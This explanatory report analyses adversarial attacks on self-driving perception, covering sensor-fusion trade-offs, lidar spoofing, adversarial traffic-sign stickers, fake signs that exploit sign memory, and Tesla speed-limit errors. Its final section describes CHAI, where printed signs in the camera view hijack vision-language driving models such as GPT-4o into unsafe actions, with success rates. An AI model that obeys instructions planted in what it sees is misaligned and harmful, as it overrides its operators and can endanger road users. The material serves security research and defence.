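Stripes that make a stereo camera misjudge distance do not affect lidar or radar in the same way, because neither sensor measures distance by matching images. A car with either one can compare its measured distance with the camera's estimate. How much this protects the car depends on what the software does when the two differ, and on whether an attacker can cause errors in more than one sensor.

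### What a measured distance can contradict

When an image of a pedestrian is projected onto the road from 20 to 40 metres ahead, lidar detects only the road surface, as points at ground level spread over those 20 metres. A real person standing 20 metres ahead would produce points at that distance, at heights of up to 1.7 metres. In the opposite case, the painted wall, the picture showed open road but the lidar in Mark Rober's Lexus measured a surface there.

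Lidar is less useful against something solid, such as a life-size cardboard figure, because it may record too few points to show that the figure is flat. If a lidar's beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically, about 12 rows of points land on a person 20 metres away, but only about 4 at 60 metres. Detectors therefore have to recognise distant objects from very few points, which also makes those objects easier to fake.

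### Early and late fusion

Software can combine the sensors' data before or after detecting objects. In late fusion, as Khan and colleagues describe it, each sensor has its own detector. The software projects the lidar's three-dimensional box onto the camera image and treats the two detections as one object if the boxes overlap enough. In early fusion, the software projects the individual lidar points onto the image, attaches the visual features found there to each point, and passes the result to a single detector. This lets the detector learn from both sensors together but requires precise calibration.

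Late fusion often uses fixed rules. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, found such rules in two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware.AI. They note that rules are easier to debug than a neural network and let engineers add safety measures directly. A network that learns to combine the sensors can be more accurate, but its training determines how much it relies on each one.

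Both designs match camera and lidar detections by direction. A single camera image gives no distance to compare with the lidar's, so a match shows that both sensors detected something in the same direction, but not necessarily at the same distance.

### Acting on either sensor or requiring both

Suppose a camera and a lidar make independent errors, and each misses 1% of real objects and raises a false alarm in 1% of cases where nothing is there. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an object, it misses an object only when both sensors do, so it misses 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of real objects. But it also brakes in 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99% of cases where nothing is there. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an object, it misses 1.99% of real objects and brakes in 0.01% of cases where nothing is there.

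The table adds attackers who can always fool the camera but can't affect the lidar.

| Situation | Brake if either sensor reports an object | Brake only if both do |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, real object missed | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| No attack, false alarm | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Camera detects a phantom, false alarm | 100% | 1% |
| Attack hides a real object from the camera, object missed | 1% | 100% |

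Each rule protects well against one of these attacks and not at all against the other. Because missing a person is usually worse than braking for nothing, a designer has good reason to let a single sensor trigger the brakes. A car built that way will also brake for a projected image.

Trusting the camera alone makes more sense when the other sensor is radar, which often detects pedestrians poorly. If radar detects 70% of them, requiring it to confirm the camera's detections would raise the share of missed pedestrians from 1% to about 31%. A missing radar echo is also weak evidence of a phantom. If a real person produces no echo 30% of the time and a projection produces none 99% of the time, a missing echo multiplies the odds of a phantom by only 3.3. For the lidar in the example, which misses 1% of real objects, a missing detection multiplies those odds by 99. Radar's limits may explain why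 the Tesla Model X braked for a projected pedestrian even though it had radar.

Real systems also use confidence scores and earlier frames, which can improve on these simple rules. However, the low error rates still depend on the sensors making different mistakes. The probability that both miss an object is

m × c,

where m is the camera's miss rate and c is the probability that the lidar misses an object the camera has already missed. If the errors are independent, c is 1%. Fog can raise it because it affects both sensors. An attacker can try to raise it to nearly 100% by designing an object that both sensors' detectors will miss.

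### False echoes, mirrors and shadows

Attackers can also target lidar alone. In a spoofing attack, the attacker fires laser pulses that the lidar registers as reflections of its own, so it records points where there is no surface. Other attacks remove real objects from the lidar's data.

Zhang and colleagues describe several practical limits on lidar spoofing. The attacker can add only a limited number of points, within a narrow range of angles. Newer lidars also have protections. For example, a sensor can vary the timing of its pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, then reject light that doesn't match. Faking an object less than 5 metres away remains difficult on a modern sensor with a robust detector.

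Despite this limit, an attacker might still make the car brake needlessly. Zhang and colleagues consider it more feasible to fake a vehicle at medium range and make it appear to move. The prediction stage may then forecast a collision, and the car may brake hard before the fake vehicle gets close. The attack has to last for many frames, which they judge possible with existing techniques.

A moving car is also hard to aim at. Most early demonstrations used stationary cars, but Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) studied spoofing at high speed and long distance in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*.

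Some attacks on lidar need no laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that flat mirrors placed near the road can mislead lidar. In *Invisible but Detected* (2025), Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues imitated the shadow of a solid object, meaning the gap it leaves in the lidar points behind it. A detector that has learned to associate shadows with objects can report an object that isn't there. The paper's defence, BB-Validator, stopped the attack in every test and kept detection accuracy high.

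### An object shaped to escape both sensors

Cao and colleagues tested whether one object could go undetected by both a camera and a lidar. A sticker changes an object's colours but hardly affects its lidar points. Changing the object's shape affects both the camera image and the lidar points, so they altered the shapes of digital models of a traffic cone, a bench and a child's ride-in car. In this white-box attack, an optimisation program moved points on each surface by about 3 centimetres on average, until neither sensor's detector recognised the object.

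| Test | Sensors | Altered object | Normal object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects added digitally to 100 recorded street scenes | Camera and lidar | Missed by both in 91–100% of scenes | Detected in every scene |
| Full-size cube on a road | Lidar only | Detected in 1 of 108 frames | Detected in 84 of 99 frames |
| Miniature cone on a model road | Camera and lidar | Missed at 18 of 20 positions | Missed at 1 of 20 positions |
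| Apollo driving in a simulator | Camera and lidar | Crashed in all 100 runs | No crashes |

Random dents of a similar size made both detectors fail in only 8% of the recorded scenes, compared with 100% for the optimised cone. This is good evidence that the optimisation, rather than damage to the object's shape, caused the failures. Objects designed for one pair of detectors also worked on other pairs about 75% of the time, although some of these pairs shared a detector.

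The physical evidence is weaker. The researchers lost access to their test vehicle and never tested a full-size object against both sensors. They placed a miniature cone at the equivalent of 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors, but Cao and colleagues give 7 metres as the braking distance at 25 mph. A car travelling at that speed would hit the cone anyway if it first detected it at 3.5 metres. The optimised cone worked at simulated distances of 5 to 35 metres, with an average success rate above 95%.

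In these tests, the lidar still measured points on the altered objects, but the trained detector failed to recognise them as objects. A car that stopped for any solid-looking cluster of points in its path could therefore resist this attack, but it might also stop for spray or a drifting plastic bag.

Zhu and colleagues extended this kind of attack to radar in 2024. According to their abstract, quoted in Robophilosophy's *Malicious Attacks Against Autonomous Vehicles*, two small objects continuously hid a car from a test vehicle that used lidar, camera and radar. Adding a third sensor therefore does not guarantee that at least one of them will remain reliable.

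### False lidar points in line with a real car

An attacker can deceive a fusion system without touching the camera. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) began by simulating ordinary spoofing, in which false lidar points appear where the camera detects nothing. Against three of the four fusion models they tested, the attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time. The fourth, EPNET, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

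The attacker then puts the false points in line with a real car. The car's box in the camera image marks out a pyramid of space, called a frustum, that widens with distance. Points anywhere in that frustum project into the same box, so the camera image appears consistent with them. The attacker needs to know roughly where the real car is, but doesn't need to know anything about the victim's software.

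In one example, a real car was 25 metres away and produced 238 lidar points. Hallyburton and colleagues added 20 false points about 7 metres behind it, and the fusion model placed the car at the false position. The driving software would then overestimate the distance to the car.

They simulated over 75 million attacks on seven models, four of which used fusion. For nearly every target car 15 to 40 metres away, at least one combination of distance and number of points made the model detect a false object. This measure of success is generous because it counts the best of many attempts, and a real attacker might not know which combination would work. The result shows that the weakness is widespread, but not how often a single attempt would succeed.

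A tracker can reject an object that suddenly jumps, but a gradual change can get past it. In a simulated highway case, five successive false detections over one second made the car ahead appear to pull away. A cruise-control system relying on that track could speed up towards that car. In another test, Hallyburton and colleagues altered recorded sensor data and ran it through Apollo, which commanded emergency braking for a false object. They also placed false points in a physical demonstration, but the car under attack was stationary.

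Two existing checks on lidar data performed badly. CARLO rejects an object if many laser beams appear to pass through it. It missed 92% to 100% of the frustum attacks, because the real car blocked most of the beams that would have exposed the fake. An attacker could also make CARLO reject a real object by placing false points behind it. ShadowCatcher, which looks for unnatural lidar shadows, missed 58% to 91% of the attacks on fusion models and wrongly rejected 64% to 97% of real objects. Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt both checks because the original code was unavailable, which may have affected the results.

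The defence tests used false points behind the real car. *MirrorGuard*'s opacity test could in principle catch these, because a laser beam would have to pass through the car to reach them. An attacker could instead put the points in front of the car, where CARLO might work better.

Apparent size can help expose a false distance if that distance is large enough. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide and 25 metres away is 72 pixels wide in the image. At a false distance of 32 metres, it would have to be 2.3 metres wide, which is possible for a truck. At 40 metres, it would have to be 2.9 metres wide, which is implausible for any ordinary road vehicle. Detecting a smaller shift requires a second measurement of distance, and Duke University's *WARNING* suggests three-dimensional cameras or data shared between nearby cars.

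### Attacks that deceive both sensors separately

An attacker could also create the same false object in both sensors, using a separate device for each. Khan and colleagues simulated this with an infrared pattern for the camera and false points for the lidar. Their model detected the resulting pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) repeated the simulation in 400 recorded scenes, and the model accepted the false object in 342 of them, or 85.5%.

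Neither study used attack hardware. The researchers pasted pictures into camera images and added clusters of points to lidar recordings, which assumes that the hardest part of the attack has already worked. On a road, camera filters would block much of the infrared light, and sunlight could wash out the rest. The attacker would also have to align both signals while the car moved. At 20 metres per second, the car travels a metre during a timing error of a twentieth of a second.

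It is also unclear how well these results test fusion. Both studies used PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues classify as a lidar-only model. Khan and Hasan describe a pipeline that adds image features to the lidar points, but they report no comparison with the false points alone, so the detector might have accepted the object without the camera data. The false objects also came from recordings of real cars and pedestrians, so a good detector should recognise many of them. The 85.5% is therefore weak evidence that agreement between the sensors caused the error.

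*Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes a more recent attack, the Perspective-Shift Attack, which a group from Munich presented at the VehicleSec conference in August 2026. The attacker puts a special tape over the lidar or the camera. Like scratching a lens, this requires access to one particular car, but both sensors are on the outside, and an owner may not notice the tape.

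If the tape shifts the apparent direction of incoming light, as the attack's name suggests, lidar could measure an object's distance correctly and still put it in the wrong place. At 40 metres, an error of 2 degrees would shift an object's measured position sideways by 1.4 metres, enough to place a car partly in the next lane. Tape on only one sensor should make the camera and lidar disagree about many objects at once, which a calibration check could detect. Matching errors in both sensors would be harder to detect.

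### Where fusion was tested and where it was assumed

As Khan and colleagues found, researchers often recommend fusion as a defence without testing it. The later paper *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, for example, lists fusion among several possible defences against its camouflage pattern but does not test it. Lidar could plausibly help, because the pattern changes the position estimated from camera images but not the vehicle's real distance. The paper warns, however, that results may vary between fusion methods.

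The experiments that tested combined sensors produced mixed results. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on the camera alone had little effect on safety, while attacks on lidar did much more harm, because the fusion system relied heavily on lidar. The attacker in that study altered data inside the car rather than the scene outside, so the study does not show how easy a physical attack would be.

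Other fusion systems depend more on the camera. Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026) reports that laser interference reduced object recognition and disturbed the combination of camera and lidar data. A lightweight detector identified such attacks with over 90% accuracy. *Robustness Analysis of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion Algorithms Under Adversarial Attacks* reports preliminary results for five camera-radar fusion methods, which all became less accurate as the researchers blurred the camera image more.

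| Study | What the attack affected | Result with combined sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Hallyburton and colleagues, ordinary spoofing | Lidar | Usually failed against three of four models |
| Hallyburton and colleagues, frustum attack | Lidar, in line with a real car | Could fool every model |
| *What Would Trojans Do?* | Camera or lidar data | Little harm through the camera, more through lidar |
| Vanderbilt University | Camera | Disturbed fusion |
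| Camera-radar study | Camera | Accuracy fell as blur increased |
| Cao and colleagues | Camera and lidar | Both missed the object in most tests |
| Zhu and colleagues | Camera, lidar and radar | Hid a car continuously |

The strongest evidence for sensor fusion is its resistance to ordinary lidar spoofing, which puts a false object in the lidar data. A projected pedestrian is a false object in the camera image, and a system that rejects objects detected only by lidar may still brake for one detected only by the camera. To find out, researchers would have to project a pedestrian in front of a lidar-equipped car and record whether it brakes.

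*What Would Trojans Do?* also tested a form of fusion designed for security, which combines lidar tracks with detections from a single camera and monitors the sensors for suspicious differences. This made the attacks significantly less successful. But the monitor would have nothing to detect if both sensors missed the same object, as a camera and lidar did with Cao and colleagues' traffic cone.

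## Altered traffic signs, from laboratory models to cars on sale

Adding lidar or radar does little to prevent attacks on traffic sign recognition, because only the camera can read signs. An attacker can put stickers on a stop sign so that a car misses or misreads it, or display a picture that the car mistakes for a sign. For years, researchers tested these attacks mainly on their own models. Tests on production cars have since shown that hiding a real sign is much harder than the laboratory results suggested, while making a false one appear may be easier.

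### Why depth is little help

A stop sign with stickers on it is still a real, flat sign in its proper place. A sticker a tenth of a millimetre thick, on a sign 20 metres away, changes the stereo disparity by less than a ten-thousandth of a pixel (for cameras 30 centimetres apart with a focal length of 1,000 pixels). The stickers also don't change how the sign moves through the image. Neither GhostBusters' depth network nor its context network would have a basis for rejecting the sign.

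If the stickers make the detector miss the sign completely, lidar may still record a flat plate on a pole. At close range, an eight-sided outline would suggest a stop sign. A speed-limit sign has a less distinctive shape, and lidar can't show which number is on it. Roads also have many other plates on poles, including advertisements and the backs of signs.

Context is more useful because a map can list the sign, and the car may have read it correctly in an earlier frame. Some production cars store earlier readings, which can hinder or help an attack.

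### Stickers in the laboratory and on one car

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues published a method called "robust physical perturbations" (RP2). They put printed black and white stickers on traffic signs, which made a classifier mislabel the signs. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first study of how robust sign classifiers are. The method optimised the stickers over a range of physical conditions, as Athalye and colleagues had done with their turtle. A second paper in 2018 extended the method to object detectors, which could then miss the sign altogether.

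In more recent laboratory work, Ji and colleagues fit their patches to the edge of the sign and leave the number or symbol clear, so that drivers are less likely to notice the patches. They report success rates of up to 90%, but they attacked classifiers, not detectors.

The 2019 paper *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* went further and tested a production car. Its researchers, from the automotive supplier Harman, altered speed-limit signs so that the car would read a different limit. They had no access to the car's model, so they made about 1,500 designs using their own classifiers. They showed the designs on a television, photographed them from many positions and checked whether the photographs fooled a different classifier. About 100 designs did so from more than 90% of the positions. They picked the most promising of these by hand, printed them at full size and drove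 past them at 30 to 70 km/h.

Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and they did so on almost every lap. This figure applies only to designs that had passed the selection. The researchers had originally expected fewer than 5% to transfer. But an attacker could select designs in the same way, so the selection doesn't make the attack unrealistic. A bigger limitation is that the 40% includes signs that froze the car's recognition system for about a minute without making it show a false speed limit. The test also covered only one car, so it could not show how common the weakness was.

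### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested attacks more widely in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They looked for published attacks that had kept signs from being detected in physical tests and had also worked on unfamiliar models, and found three: RP2, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None of the code was public, so they rebuilt each attack with advice from its original researchers. On the original models, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE worked about as well as the published versions, and the rebuilt SIB worked better.

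They built each attack for stop signs and 25 mph signs using two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. They then tried the printed results on four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the cars were four of these five: a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra, a Mazda CX-30 and a Hyundai Tucson. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits; one car could do both. They tested six versions of the attacks on each of the five pairings of car and sign, making 30 combinations.

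The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. A driver started about 50 metres from the sign and passed it at 5 mph, three times for each combination. Wang and colleagues judged an attack by the car's display rather than by the detector's output in each frame. An attack succeeded if the display did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed-limit sign. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

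| Car | Sign | Combinations tested | Combinations that hid the sign | Car remembers signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 6 | 0 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 mph | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 6 | 0 | Yes |

Two combinations hid the sign in all three runs, and the other 28 never did. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. The published rates were a poor guide to which attack would work. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, but its Faster R-CNN version hid C2's stop sign every time. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and its paper had reported success against a commercial car, but it failed in all 30 of its runs.

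Three runs are too few to show that an attack always or never works. An attack that works 37% of the time would still succeed in all three runs one time in twenty, and one that works 63% of the time would fail in all three equally often. The 84 runs without a success are better evidence that these attacks rarely transfer to such cars, although they involved only four cars and one location.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure is probably too high, because they added up the sales of all five candidate brands but tested only one model from each of four of them. A brand may use different cameras and software in its other models.

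### How a car remembers a sign

Because the success rate was low, the researchers checked whether the cars remembered signs. They showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, removed it, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where the sign had been.

C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there. Their displays showed a new speed limit once the car had passed the spot where the sign had been, and C2 kept displaying a stop sign until it got there. This happened in every run, even after the longest wait tested, 60 seconds. An ordinary tracker typically keeps a lost object for at most three seconds. C1 did not retain the stop sign after any of the waits.

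Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation, because the car stores the sign's type and location until it has passed that location. This design is sensible because a stop sign still applies when a truck blocks the camera's view of it. The cars could not have taken the signs from a map, because the researchers had put them up temporarily on a roof.

This memory is a simple use of scene context over time. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker must prevent detection for the whole approach, because the car can store the sign after a single detection. For the same reason, a false sign has to fool the detector only once.

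### The mathematics of a remembered sign

Suppose a car has N separate chances to detect a sign during its approach, and the outcomes are independent. If an attack hides a real sign with probability h at each chance, the sign stays hidden throughout with probability

hᴺ.

If a false sign fools the detector with probability a at each chance, the car stores it with probability

1 − (1 − a)ᴺ.

The car's memory stores any sign, real or false, that the car detects even once. If the car has ten chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides a real sign 90% of the time at each chance hides it for the whole approach only 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time. A false sign that fools the detector only 10% of the time at each chance is still detected at least once 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of the time.

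| Chances to detect the sign | Real sign stays hidden, h = 90% | False sign appears, a = 10% | Real sign stays hidden, h = 50% | False sign appears, a = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 19% | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% | 3% | 97% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Wang and colleagues use a similar calculation, but allow an attack's success rate to change with distance. They divide the approach into n equal stretches and measure the success rate in each one, hᵢ for hiding or aᵢ for appearing. The number of chances is m = d/(vt), where d is the distance from which the system can normally detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the shortest detection that the car will store. Their two measures are

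SysHA = the product over all stretches of hᵢ^(m/n)

for hiding attacks, and

SysAA = 1 − the product over all stretches of (1 − aᵢ)^(m/n)

for appearing attacks. If the rate is the same in every stretch, these reduce to the simpler formulas, with m in place of N.

A car would usually have fewer than ten chances if each one took a second. Wang and colleagues assume that a sign is in view for at least two to five seconds at normal speeds, and they plot their formulas for two to five chances. When they apply the measures to real attacks, they average the results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second. The shorter values of t give many more than ten chances.

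A hiding attack can fail if it is weak over one range of distances. In a white-box test, RP2 hid a stop sign in almost every frame when the camera was 20 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. The average over all distances was 56.8%. At 30 mph, a car that needs one second to store a sign has 2.2 chances to do so over 30 metres, and the formula gives the attack a 15% success rate. If the car needs half a second, the rate falls to 2%. The researchers' averaged figure is 6.6%.

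The same calculation can reverse the ranking of two attacks, as it does for the hiding and appearing versions of SIB. The hiding version succeeded more often in individual frames. With memory included, the appearing version had a success rate of 87.6% against the model it was built on, compared with 45.1% for the hiding version. Against other models, the rates were 64.2% and 12.4%, respectively.

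These formulas probably exaggerate the effect of memory, because a car's chances to detect a sign are not independent. The stickers, the light and the model stay the same throughout the approach, so an attack that works at one moment is likely to work at the next. If every chance during an approach had the same outcome, an attack with a 90% success rate would hide the sign 90% of the time, however many chances the car had.

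### Does memory explain the failures?

The three hiding attacks succeeded in an average of 39.1% of frames across six other research models. Accounting for memory reduced this average to 12.6%, much closer to the 6.67% measured on the cars. Wang and colleagues conclude that memory may be a major reason the attacks failed.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 12.6% is for 25 to 35 mph and the cars were travelling at 5 mph. A car takes 3.7 seconds to cover 50 metres at 30 mph and 22 seconds at 5 mph, so the slower car has about six times as many chances to detect the sign. If those chances were independent, an attack that worked in 39% of frames would almost never hide a sign at 5 mph. The two combinations that succeeded must have hidden the sign nearly all the time. The slow speed also means the tests may underestimate how well hiding attacks work on a normal road.

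The results don't fit the explanation very well either. Both successful attacks were against C2, which has the memory, while all six combinations failed against C1, which doesn't. If memory were the main obstacle, C1 should have been easier to attack. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the test may have counted an attack on C1 as a failure if the car displayed the stop sign even briefly. Still, differences between the cars' detectors probably matter at least as much as memory. The researchers could not examine the detectors because the manufacturers keep them secret.

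A carmaker could make false signs harder to plant by requiring more evidence before the car stores a sign. In the example with ten chances, requiring two detections instead of one would reduce the false sign's success rate from 65% to 26%, but it would also raise the probability that the real sign stays hidden from 35% to 74%. Carmakers face the same kind of trade-off when they decide whether one sensor or two must report an object before the car brakes. The car would still rarely miss an unaltered sign, because a good detector recognises it at nearly every chance.

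The result of an attack that makes a car misread a sign depends on which reading the car's memory keeps. If it keeps the first, the attack has to work from far away, when the sign is small in the image. If a later reading replaces the first, an attack on a speed-limit sign only has to work just before the car passes it. Wang and colleagues did not test such attacks, so it is unclear which reading the cars keep.

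### Pictures that a car reads as signs

If memory makes appearing attacks easier, they should work well on production cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, published in November 2025, describes one such attack, DiffSign, which makes a car recognise a traffic sign in a picture that most people would take for graffiti or a logo.

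DiffSign generates a picture with a text-to-image model, then repeatedly adjusts it so that a detector recognises it as the chosen sign and it also matches a written description of something else, such as a ghost. Matching this description helps to keep out obvious features of the sign, such as the word "STOP".

This works because people and detectors rely on different features. When the researchers removed the text from a stop sign, only 19% of participants recognised it as a stop sign, but the detector still recognised it in 82% of images. Removing the shape or colour reduced the detector's rate further, to 62% and 69% respectively. In a separate survey of 121 people, 21% thought that DiffSign's pictures showed a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. The pictures were still somewhat conspicuous, as only 41% of respondents thought they were likely to appear in daily life.

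The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres wide and tested them outdoors. A detector recognised the false 5 km/h sign in 97% to 99% of frames, by day and at night. The false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but only 47.8% at night.

They then tested two production cars from different brands, placing the posters either in front of the car or to one side. One car was supposed to recognise a 5 km/h limit and the other a sign warning of children crossing. They drove past ten times in each arrangement and cleared the car's memory between runs. The overall success rate was 97%.

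The gap between 97% for DiffSign and 6.67% for the hiding attacks is consistent with an effect of memory, but it is weak evidence for one. The two studies used different attacks, signs and measures of success, and probably different cars. DiffSign is also a newer attack that transfers unusually well. Its false speed limit already fooled a research detector in almost every frame, so memory could have added very little.

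The stop sign at night would be a better test. The paper states that memory would raise the sign's success rate from 47.8% to 100%. If each chance is independent and has the same success rate, the formula gives 73% for two chances and 96% for five. The result could reach 100% if the sign works in every frame at close range, which is plausible because it failed mostly at longer distances. But the researchers did not try this sign on a production car. The clearest experiment would be to show cars with and without memory a false sign that works in only some frames, and count how often each car displays it.

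A car may also need to detect the sign early enough to brake, even if a single detection stores it in memory. In a simulator, a car stopped for DiffSign's false stop sign in all ten runs, but never for SIB's, which the detector recognised only at short range.

### Defences against false signs

Because the car remembers signs, a defence against a hiding attack only has to make the sign detectable long enough for the car to store it, while a defence against a false sign has to work for the whole approach.

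DiffSign tested three programs designed to find and remove adversarial patches. The strongest, NutNet, reduced the attack's success rate to 44%. At that rate, an attack with five independent chances would still succeed at least once 94% of the time. With NutNet, the detector also recognised only 4% of genuine signs, which makes NutNet useless in a car. Another program, NAPGuard, preserved 97% of genuine detections, but the attack still succeeded 83% of the time. DiffSign's pictures look natural, so they lack many of the features that such programs search for.

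ContraNet, which checks whether a picture's meaning matches its label, was more promising. It detected DiffSign's pictures when they contained no text, but missed some with text. The researchers suggest giving text more weight in detectors. A car could then reject a supposed stop sign that lacks the word "STOP", and an attacker who added the word would make the fake obvious to people. This would help less with signs that have only a symbol, and wouldn't help against a projected copy of a genuine sign.

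Depth would rarely expose a DiffSign poster, which is as flat as a real sign. A 5 km/h limit on a motorway should look suspicious, and checking it against a map could show that it is wrong. The researchers point out that an attacker could also put the picture on the back of a vehicle or on a pedestrian's T-shirt. In that case, the sign's movement would reveal that it is fake.

### Wrong speed limits without an attacker

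Cars also get speed limits wrong when nobody has altered the signs. The Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be drove a Tesla running FSD for about 400 kilometres over three days in July 2026. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports that the car recognised the 30 km/h signs beside the road but often displayed a limit of 50. Landymore's *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (2026) reports that the displayed limit was wrong in 90% of the 30 km/h zones. The car also did not show the correct limit in any of six cycle streets, where Belgian law gives cyclists priority.

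The word "misreads" in the first headline is therefore misleading. The camera and detector worked correctly, and the error arose somewhere between recognising the sign and deciding which limit applied. The software may not have carried the limit through the whole zone, or a stored or default limit of 50 may have replaced the sign's value. Tesla did not respond to the reporters' request for comment, and the published results are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

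If a stored limit did replace the correct one, the case shows that using maps to reject false signs can also lead a car to reject real ones.

The car's speed is weaker evidence of an error than its display. FSD averaged 44 km/h in the zones where it exceeded the limit, but this may have been deliberate. Tesla asks for permission to exceed the detected limit in certain cases, to suit the surrounding traffic, in *Article 39*, its page on the exemptions it wants for FSD. The US regulator, NHTSA, is also examining how FSD handles signs, and has asked Tesla for information about responses to signals, signs and lane markings that may break traffic law.

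A sign can also be real and correctly read, but not apply at that moment. In a 100-day trial in Australia, described by the University of Queensland (2026), the driver had to intervene more than 90% of the time at speed limits that apply only at certain hours, such as those near schools. In one case, FSD obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening. Judging whether the sign applied required the time of day, which neither a better detector nor a distance measurement would have provided.

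These failure rates are far higher than the 6.67% that Wang and colleagues measured for deliberate attacks. The comparison is rough, because the Belgian and Australian tests used one company's system on roads that were difficult for it, and the errors were of a different kind. Still, it suggests that a carmaker could prevent more wrong speed limits by improving how its software applies the signs it has already recognised than by defending against stickers.

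The Flemish transport ministry, which approved FSD in Belgium, says the driver remains fully responsible for correcting such errors. Relying on the driver works fairly well against stickers, since the driver can still read a stop sign that the car has missed. It works less well when the car displays a false limit, because a driver who did not notice the sign may trust the display. Johanna.be compared the display to a passenger who keeps assuring the driver that the limit is 50.

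## Misleading signs and patches against driving models that use language

A self-driving car needs general knowledge to decide when to obey a crossing guard's sign or a school-zone limit. Object detectors lack this knowledge, so researchers have begun to build driving systems around vision-language models, which have it and answer in text. Vision-language-action models also output a path for the car to follow.

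### How a language model drives

Dolphins, an open-source research model, works in three steps:

1. A vision encoder receives the camera image at 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into 576 small squares. It turns each square into a list of numbers called a token.
2. A connecting layer passes these image tokens to a language model, which also receives an instruction in text, such as a question about what the car should do.
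3. The language model writes its answer one piece at a time, choosing each piece on the basis of the image, the instruction and what it has already written.

Other models vary this design. DriveLM takes images from six cameras and works through a chain of questions, such as whether there is a pedestrian ahead, before it chooses an action. LeapVAD lists the critical objects in the scene, then decides with either a fast process or a slower one that reasons more. NVIDIA's Alpamayo writes brief reasoning and outputs a path.

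*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes the appeal of driving models that use language as common-sense reasoning in situations too rare to appear in training data. For example, self-driving cars have struggled with road workers who direct traffic with signs. The same reasoning could help against fake signs, since a model that can recognize an advertisement might ignore a stop sign inside one. But such a model can also read any other text in view and act on it.

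### Signs that act as instructions

CHAI ("command hijacking against embodied AI") is an attack that uses a readable sign in the camera's view to instruct the vehicle to do something unsafe. It is a black-box attack, but the attacker can send the model test images and knows its standing instructions.

Whether a driving model obeys a sign can depend on the sign's colours as well as its words. In one street scene with pedestrians crossing, DriveLM, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, ignored a sign telling it to proceed but obeyed the same word in different colours. Burbano and colleagues therefore search for wording and colours in two stages. A second language model proposes short commands and uses the target's responses to improve them. A search program then tries combinations of command and colour on several images at once, to find one sign that works in many views. When the aim was to make GPT-4o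 drive on, the success rate was 84%, compared with 66% for the listed commands in plain colours and 58% for optimised colours with a randomly chosen command.

The table compares CHAI with SceneTAP, an earlier attack that designs new misleading text for each image. CloudTrack is a program that helps a drone find a particular car, and InternVL is an open model. The figures show how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

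| Task | Setting | Model | No attack | SceneTAP | CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (DriveLM) | Sign added digitally to street photographs | GPT-4o | 6.2% | 55.7% | 81.8% |
| | | InternVL | 29.4% | 47.7% | 54.7% |
| Drone landing | Sign added to simulated images | GPT-4o | 0% | 6.3% | 72.8% |
| | | InternVL | 15.5% | 26.5% | 66.4% |
| Finding a car (CloudTrack) | Sign added to simulated images | GPT-4o | 0% | 77.0% | 92.0% |
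| | | InternVL | 14.5% | 42.5% | 92.5% |
| Small robotic vehicle | Printed sign on the obstacle ahead | GPT-4o | 4.3% | Not tested | 87.8% |
| | | InternVL | 17.4% | Not tested | 54.3% |
| Small robotic vehicle | Printed sign beside the route | GPT-4o | 4.3% | Not tested | 92.5% |
| | | InternVL | 17.4% | Not tested | 42.1% |

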